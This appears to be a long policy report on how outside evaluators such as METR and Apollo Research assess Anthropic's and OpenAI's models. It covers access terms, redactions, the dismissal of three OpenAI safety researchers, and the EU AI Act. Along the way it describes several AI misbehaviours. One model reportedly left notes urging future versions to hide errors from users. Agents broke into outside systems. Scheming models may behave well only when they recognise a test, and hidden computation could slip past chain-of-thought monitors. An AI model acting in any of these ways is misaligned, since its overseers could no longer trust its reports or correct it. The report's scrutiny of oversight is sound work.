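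METR also admits that wanting good relations with the companies affected its work. It was slow to object to redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which made the report less useful to a customer or regulator who wants to know which developer has the weakest safeguards. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that it reversed any of them to please a company.

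### Two reviews of one Anthropic report

METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on very different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed no conclusions. The review appeared on October 20, five days after Anthropic announced much wider access for METR, but METR had agreed to the work earlier and did it on the older terms. In a heading in the post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarized the result as METR questioning the report's methods but agreeing that the risk was low.

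METR saw far more when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project from August 12 to October 29. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

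Most of the evidence behind that estimate is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states in its first paragraph that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the removed material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers would need that analysis to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue, and METR was not confident in its own view on the subject.

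Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR is worried about. That may well be true of much of the material. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, as McCandlish acknowledged, and readers can't tell how much of the redacted material was withheld for each reason.

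Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, writing for herself and not for METR, had argued against relying on this kind of trust in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra points out that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An expert's signature can replace the evidence when other experts would check that evidence the same way and reach the same answer. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Other researchers might have read the evidence differently, so withholding it was a bigger drawback than it would be in a field with agreed methods.

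METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

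Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out the doubt. Only someone with both versions could notice the omission. The doubt mattered because of a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

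### What readers can infer from METR's statements

METR now opens many of its reports with a short note on the terms of the review. A "scope and access" statement describes what METR could examine. A "redaction summary" describes what the developer could remove from METR's text, whether it removed anything, and whether the cuts affected the conclusions. These terms have changed over time.

| Work | What METR saw | What the developer controlled | What METR could say about redactions |
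|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 pilots | Early model versions, without fine-tuning in OpenAI's case | All disclosure outside the company | Nothing to outsiders |
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one formal employee interview | Review of METR's text before publication | Whether Anthropic's cuts to its own report were justified and important |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models with raw reasoning; non-public information from four companies | Redaction of its own non-public information; silent exit; no approval of the report | Whether cuts were important to the conclusions, in METR's judgement |
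| Misalignment review, October 20, 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto; redaction of any part | That Anthropic made no redactions |
| Acceleration assessment, November 5, 2026 | Internal data, results for unreleased models, about fifteen interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | That Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, and which conclusions depended on it |
| Employee-level access, announced October 15, 2026 | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors see them | Narrow redactions; no veto | What kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees |

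The review of October 20 had no redactions, so the public can read all of METR's published reasoning about Anthropic's report. But METR had nothing to compare that report with, so it probably would not have known if Anthropic had left out an incident. In the acceleration assessment, METR had good evidence for its conclusions, but the public must take many of them on trust.

Readers may learn less from a clean redaction summary than they think. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR states that, apart from the cuts it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. They did remove interesting details that supported its main claims, but METR judged them not important enough to mention. Another evaluator might have judged differently. Readers also never see a redaction summary for a review that the developer vetoed.

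These statements still help to divide responsibility after a failure. Suppose a model causes harm through a fault in its training, and the evaluator stated in an earlier review that it had seen only a risk report. It would be unfair to blame the evaluator for overlooking training records it never had. If the statement instead lists those records among the evidence, the evaluator should have to explain why it missed the fault. Without a statement, the developer and the evaluator can give different accounts of who knew what.

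### METR's proposal and Anthropic's tiers

On October 14, 2026, METR proposed how outsiders should assess a developer's unreleased models to determine the worst plausible results of the developer's own use of its agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. This would include the company's model-training code and simulation tools, which would let an evaluator retrain a model with one thing changed and see whether a bad behaviour still appears. METR could not do this after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI excluded the effects of training from the investigation.

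METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In its transparency policy, METR asks for the right to disclose whether a developer has redacted anything and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted material.

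The proposal includes a warning that the work gives no assurance of safety, so a developer can't fairly present a completed assessment as clearance to release a model. The warning also limits METR's responsibility. METR must defend its findings and methods, but it has not promised that nothing will go wrong. The warning will protect the public only if developers and journalists repeat it. In 2023, people took METR for an auditor even though it had not promised any oversight.

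Anthropic announced its new arrangement the next day. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. It is setting up three tiers of access:

- **Narrow review.** The evaluator investigates a limited question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report on these terms.
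- **Wider information.** The evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can make redactions, and the evaluator can challenge them in public.
- **Employee-like access.** The evaluator has similar publication rights and can use internal systems much as Anthropic's risk assessment teams do. METR is so far the only one at this level.

Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

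Accounts differ on what the exceptions are. NDTV, which carried the Reuters story, reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network) will be off limits to METR. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, Anthropic may ask METR to remove the same material from its reports. If METR can see the architecture but not describe it, it can at least state whether a conclusion depends on the architecture. Otherwise, it has to rely on Anthropic's word.

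In its 2025 checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that the model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between the words it writes. A model that did could think through a plan without putting it in its chain of thought, so monitors who read the reasoning would miss it. An evaluator with no access to the architecture could not check this directly, even with an employee's laptop.

METR did its October 20 and November 5 reviews under earlier arrangements, so they are weak evidence of how the new rights will work. Anthropic made its large cuts in November under a right to remove any non-public information. Narrower redaction rights should lead to fewer cuts, but the secrets Anthropic most wants to protect may again be the best evidence of risk.

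### The choice of evaluator

Anthropic decides who evaluates it. It sensibly states that evaluators should have expertise and should not own shares in the company or depend on it. A developer could still choose the most lenient of several evaluators who meet these criteria. Evaluators who hope to reach the highest tier may also favor the kind of report they think will get them there.

METR's record is the best reply to the concern that Anthropic rewards only praise. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and five months later Anthropic gave METR much more access. METR also takes no payment for assessing risk, according to METR's *Featured Research*, although companies give it access and free use of their models. But METR's good conduct does not fix the way reviewers are selected, since another developer could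 choose a weaker reviewer, and Anthropic could do so later.

It would be better if someone other than the managers under review made the choice. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of the company's board, might do this. The Trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

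### Six people and 481 million transcripts

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag that big banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience, and that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. In his experience, a small team finds real problems in the areas it reaches and leaves the rest unexamined.

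Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into outside systems. Six people who each read one transcript a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need more than 600 years to read them all. An automatic filter narrowed the collection to 9.2 million, which would still take them almost 13 years.

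Random sampling, which works well when misconduct is fairly common, would not help much. Anthropic found four serious incidents. If each appeared in only one transcript, a random sample of 100,000 transcripts would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any of them.

Evaluators do not have to read everything to find problems. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, and a conversation may lead METR to a problem much faster than a search would. Preparing evidence for an outsider can also lead a developer to find its own mistakes. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, in one of those transcripts before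 METR had read the set.

A team of six could do more by testing how Anthropic searches than by repeating the search. It could hide transcripts of known incidents among other transcripts and count how many of them Anthropic's tools find, and it could ask which collections the company left out of the search. Neither test would prove that nothing else happened, but they would give outsiders some idea of how far to trust a search that finds nothing. Krell's own test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

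### Dependence on goodwill

A reader of the Frontier Risk Report commented on METR's Substack page that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR does not need the developers' money, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. But it depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and it has acknowledged that this dependence affected both the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face investigation.

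The October terms reduce the problem. When a company can veto a review, the evaluator has a reason to soften it before the company asks. Anthropic no longer has that power over METR's findings, and METR can dispute a redaction publicly. Anthropic would also look bad if it ended a well-publicised arrangement straight after a critical report. But the arrangement remains voluntary, and Anthropic might be able to give another reason for ending it.

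A developer with valuable secrets could cite security as a reason to cut an evaluator's access. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both events as near misses and spent more on security. If a developer cut access after events like these, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was protecting its secrets or punishing a bad review.

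## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). He promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems. On September 29, OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies. The Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements plausibly meet the Accord but fall well short of Altman's pledge.

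### The pledge and the Accord

An external auditor can work from a fixed list of questions, while an employee can usually look up a document that nobody mentioned and ask whichever colleague seems likely to know about it. OpenAI connects the new agreements to the less demanding promise, writing that they support its commitments under the Accord, "where we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. He takes this as a sign that the company is backing away from it, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to what Altman described.

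People who remember the pledge may assume that an assessor would notice whatever an employee would. If a model then does harm, they will ask why four organisations working with OpenAI missed the problem, even though OpenAI may have let those organisations examine only other things.

### What each assessor may examine and publish

The four assessors have quite different jobs, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and their own announcements.

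| Assessor | Subject | Length and pay | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; paid | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for cuts to confidential evidence |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers one run; unpaid | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
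| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site; unpaid | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Continuing collaboration; paid | Findings as the work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores for the results. METR may sample saved copies of the model from this run, along with records of its attempts and of what OpenAI's monitors flagged. Within those limits, METR decides what to look for. It has also agreed in outline to test the monitors, but Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported that the two sides were still discussing the scope. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the alignment assessment will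 be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the research lab Transluce, describes a review of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main training. Transluce wants to know how well the tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is getting a high score without doing what the scorer intended. It also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That study may be the most useful for dividing responsibility, because a good test prevents little harm if the company releases the model despite a bad result.

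Goodfire, which specialises in studying what happens inside models, is closer to a contractor than an overseer. OpenAI pays it, and OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But if it misses a fault while helping OpenAI debug a training run, it has failed its client, and the public should not treat its involvement as a guarantee.

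METR and Transluce take no fee but can accept computing credits. Apollo should disclose any fee alongside its conclusions, even though a fee would not necessarily bias them. OpenAI has set out protocols on conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and disputes.

The publication terms are better than those of a smaller exercise last summer. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and kept its devices on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. CNA reported that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had cut. Under the November terms, Apollo can at least tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions.

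### The four claims Apollo will test

Apollo studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. It calls this subversion, meaning a model's attempt to undermine the mechanisms meant to keep it, or a later version of it, under human control. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites an example that OpenAI itself published. During training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.

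Apollo will test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted subversion when OpenAI used them internally.
- If a model did reason about subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims, which depend on one another. For example, if Apollo searches the records of internal use and finds no attempted subversion, that is reassuring only if Apollo would have recognised an attempt, which depends largely on whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. If Apollo can't support the claim about detectability, it should not put much weight on finding no attempts.

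The claim about detectability may also be the hardest to check, because Apollo may need to see the model's architecture, as METR would at Anthropic. OpenAI can withhold information to protect intellectual property, and its architecture is among its most closely guarded. In September, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". An assessor who cannot see the architecture would struggle to tell which account is right.

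### Why Apollo wants to see training

Developers used to bring in outside evaluators mostly to test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that this is not enough to detect scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. It wants outsiders to carry out training-run assessments. An assessor would examine saved copies of the model from different stages of training, the tasks and scores used to train it, records of its attempts at those tasks, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

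Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. A finished model that passes every test may therefore be well behaved, or it may be good at recognising tests. Training records can help assessors tell which, because a model may have shown the bad behaviour openly before it learned to hide it. The records can also reveal a scoring system that rewarded concealment, even if the finished model never conceals anything in front of an evaluator.

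Some invented numbers show how much this could help. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. A scheming model would pass the final tests 90% of the time, and an honest one would always pass. After a pass, the chance that the model is scheming is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.18

so the test has taught the assessor very little. Now suppose that training records would reveal 60% of the scheming models that pass and would never wrongly implicate an honest one. If the assessor finds nothing in the records either, the chance falls to

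(0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.08

As with hand-picked transcripts, the gain disappears if the developer supplies only clean records.

Training records also let an assessor check a developer's explanation of a good test result. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which has studied whether models resist being shut down, argues that an assessor needs this kind of access to establish whether a developer trained a model specifically to do well on a shutdown test. A model trained for the test may pass it and still resist shutdown in other situations.

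Apollo's principles for embedded evaluation go further than its agreement with OpenAI. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo thinks a truly independent assessment requires the same access an employee has, including all relevant data, logs and documents, even those the developer would prefer to hide. Apollo also considers it essential that assessors can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. The pilot, which Apollo calls a first step, meets the condition on openness much better than the one on access.

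TecnoAndroid adds that many safety researchers, including some at Apollo, think permanent outside observers could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They might have, but OpenAI's own staff saw the June alert and advised that the run could go on. An outsider would have had to see the alert, disagree with that advice and reach someone who could stop the run. Apollo's agreement lets it investigate and publish, but that is a slow process when an agent is already attacking another company.

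### Apollo's access to evidence and staff

Six people working for four months provide roughly 500 person-days, compared with 18 for the three people who spent six days on the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo should therefore be able to read more of the evidence itself and check more of the output of its AI tools. But according to Mother Jones, OpenAI in many cases approves each member of an assessor's team. Requiring approval is understandable for people who will see trade secrets, but a developer could also use it to keep out a critic.

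OpenAI will provide relevant code, training data and evaluation results, and Apollo can query copies of a model saved during training. Apollo will also receive records of training runs, including the model's scores and, where available, its reasoning. But the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. If a problem began in an earlier model, Apollo may find signs of it but have no right to investigate that model.

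OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is valuable, but unfavourable information will often also fall under one of the permitted grounds. For example, the design of a scoring system that encouraged models to hide errors would be both a trade secret and embarrassing. OpenAI could withhold the design without breaking its promise, and Apollo could not easily prove that embarrassment was the real reason.

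OpenAI could keep the record of refusals that Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose, and let someone with full access check its reasons for refusing. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee could do this. Infobae reported that the committee can see full reports and speak directly with assessors.

Apollo can interview only employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If an unapproved employee contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo must also send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI.

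These rules give OpenAI a chance to stop someone from accidentally revealing secrets. They also mean that an employee who thinks a manager ignored a warning can't discuss it properly with Apollo without the company finding out about the contact. In 2025, Anthropic let METR contact volunteers and other employees privately.

The list of approved staff could also leave out people who don't know they have useful evidence. A manager choosing interviewees for a study of subversion would probably pick alignment researchers and might not think of the on-call staff who handled the June 27 alert. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the four assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. An assessor could use those discussions to find out whom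 to interview.

### When OpenAI declines to attest

Apollo cannot publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that, for one week early in a training run, the scoring system scored summaries higher if they left out failed tests. The team fixed the fault but kept training the same model. The week falls outside the period Apollo may examine. If the engineer is right, OpenAI's claim that training gave models no incentive to subvert control is in doubt.

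Apollo should start by asking for that week's records. If OpenAI supplies them and they confirm the engineer's account, Apollo has established the finding itself. It can publish the finding, subject to redaction, and is responsible for its accuracy.

If OpenAI withholds the records but formally states that the fault occurred, Apollo can still publish. OpenAI is then responsible for the truth of that statement, much as a company's managers are when they give written statements to financial auditors. Apollo is responsible for telling readers that it relied on OpenAI's word.

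If OpenAI withholds the records and declines to attest, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said. It could write that it reached no conclusion about incentives in the part of the run it did not examine, and that OpenAI declined to attest to a relevant statement. It should not write that it found no evidence of bad incentives. Apollo would have no records showing such incentives, but readers would take the sentence to mean Apollo had looked and found nothing wrong.

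OpenAI should be responsible for most of this gap because it controls the records and could fix it by releasing them to Apollo or checking the engineer's account. Apollo also tells OpenAI what the alleged problem is when it asks for an attestation, so OpenAI can't claim that nobody had warned it if the model later hides a failure from a customer. Apollo would still have to show that it asked for the records and worded its conclusion carefully. The engineer has done what anyone could reasonably expect.

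OpenAI may have a good reason to decline. The engineer may have misremembered, or the company may not have had time to check a statement that its lawyers would treat as binding. Or it may want to hide something. Readers can't tell which unless OpenAI tells Apollo whether it considers the statement false, unverified or confidential, and lets Apollo publish the answer. If OpenAI considers the statement false, it should show Apollo why.

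Readers learn almost nothing from a note that OpenAI declined one attestation. If they also learn that the refused statement concerned a scoring fault in a particular model, customers and regulators know what to ask about. If the full report contains the engineer's account, the Safety and Security Committee can also ask, and its members should have to explain what they did with the answer.

The rule also makes it harder for the engineer to stay anonymous. To request an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what someone on a fairly short list of approved employees said, so managers may well be able to guess who it was.

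### Three dismissals

OpenAI's staff had reason to worry about being identified. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on October 1, the date given in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response.

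The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. After The Information published its story about Astra, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to an outside researcher. Balesni said the investigators identified the researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

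OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Using Signal was not an approved practice, but it was not the only reason for the dismissals. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

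The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

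The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks, and disappearing messages destroy the record that could show whether a leak occurred. Korbak calls them a basic security practice, but a saved conversation might have cleared him. OpenAI has accused three named people of serious misconduct without publicly describing what they did.

In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three researchers asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, rightly considers this an important early test. OpenAI could publish its rules without discussing anyone's personnel file, and readers could then judge whether the rules are as clear as the company claims.

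Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. Wang worries that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have an interest in how people see their dismissals, but the fear is plausible even if OpenAI acted properly. An employee who can't tell which conversation got a colleague fired has good reason to say less. The law protects some whistleblowers, but few people want to risk their careers relying on it.

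Apollo should therefore be careful about what it infers from silence. If ten approved employees mention no problem in interviews, they may not know of one, or they may prefer not to discuss it. Apollo could report how OpenAI chose the interviewees and whether anyone else from the company was present. OpenAI could do more by giving staff a protected and recorded way to speak to assessors without their managers learning who said what.

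### OpenAI's reply to critics

Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company is giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

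Ahmad has a point, since Apollo can query unreleased models and see training data and scores, which few outside evaluators have been able to do at any developer. The arrangement is also untested, which is a reason to start small. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access in September, when there were no standards either. OpenAI also decides whether to grant an assessor's request for another interviewee.

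By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were publicly disagreeing about how much Apollo could examine. Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), an article from a small Arabic-language outlet, reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had limited the assessment to one part of a single model's training. An OpenAI employee known as Roon replied that this part was the complete training run of GPT-Next, a frontier model. Nightingale warned that Apollo might not have enough access to reach a conclusion.

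Meinke and Roon may be describing the same records. A complete reinforcement learning run, for example, could be only one part of a model's training. OpenAI and Apollo could clear this up by publishing a list of the stages, models and dates that the assessment covers, and those that Apollo requested and OpenAI refused. The list need not reveal how OpenAI trains its models. After a failure, it would show whether Apollo had a chance to find the cause.

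## How the EU AI Act divides reporting duties and powers to demand information

Apollo can tell the public that OpenAI refused to show it something, but it can't make OpenAI hand the material over. The 2024 AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, demand information from an AI developer and fine the company for a misleading answer. The Act also requires companies to report certain incidents without being asked. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

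The Act places most duties on the "provider", the company that puts a model or system on the market under its own name. A model's provider is normally its developer, but the provider of a finished product may be a different company that built it on the developer's model.

### What developers must hand over

The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on its training, testing and evaluation results, but the AI Office receives this only on request. The developer must also provide separate information to companies that plan to build the model into their own AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, this information must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, though the developer can protect trade secrets. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses systemic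 risk.

Suppose the bank in the earlier example builds its own payment agent on the developer's model. If the model tends to alter activity logs, the bank needs to understand that limitation and so has a good claim to be told about it. A bank that buys a finished agent has no such claim under Article 53, because the developer owes this duty only to companies that build AI systems.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must test the models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

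The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves out near misses, whereas California's definition includes some deception by a model even when nobody has been harmed. The Act would probably not have required OpenAI to report what its staff learned from the June 27 alert, because no serious harm had followed yet.

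### Questions, evaluations and fines

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, plus any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information requested, the deadline and the possible fines. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, lawyers may reply on the developer's behalf, but the developer remains fully responsible if the reply is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

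Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for negligence as well as for deliberate deception, so a reply as careless as Anthropic's first answer to METR about pressure on the chain of thought could lead to a fine. This threat gives developers a good reason to search their records before replying, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to keep the reply as narrow as the question allows.

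If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and require access to the model through an interface for sending it queries or by other technical means, including source code. Such access would help establish whether a model tends to break into outside systems, but would be less useful for finding out who at OpenAI saw the June alert. Article 92 does not mention staff interviews or internal messages, so the AI Office would have to request written evidence on that point under Article 91.

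The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under Article 90, they can raise an alert, with facts and reasons, when they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel can't demand evidence from a developer, but it can ask the Commission to do so if it can justify the request. Its members therefore need to learn enough about a model without the developer's internal evidence to explain why they should see it.

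The AI Office may use any of these powers but has no clear duty to do so. By contrast, the EU's Court of Justice expects certifiers of medical devices to investigate once they receive evidence of a fault. If the AI Office ignored a warning sign, its officials might have to explain themselves to the European Parliament, but they would probably not have broken Article 91.

### The Code of Practice

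The Code of Practice turns the Act's general duties into more specific commitments. It is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Under the Code, developers should have qualified, independent outsiders test models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. There are two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside test if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It can also do so if it searched early for testers, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In either case, it must justify the omission in its report to the AI Office.

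The first exception depends heavily on the developer's own judgement that its new model is as safe as the last one, which is one of the things an outsider might want to check. The second could become common if few evaluators have the necessary skills. The AI Office can challenge either justification, but it would see only what the developer wrote unless it asked for more.

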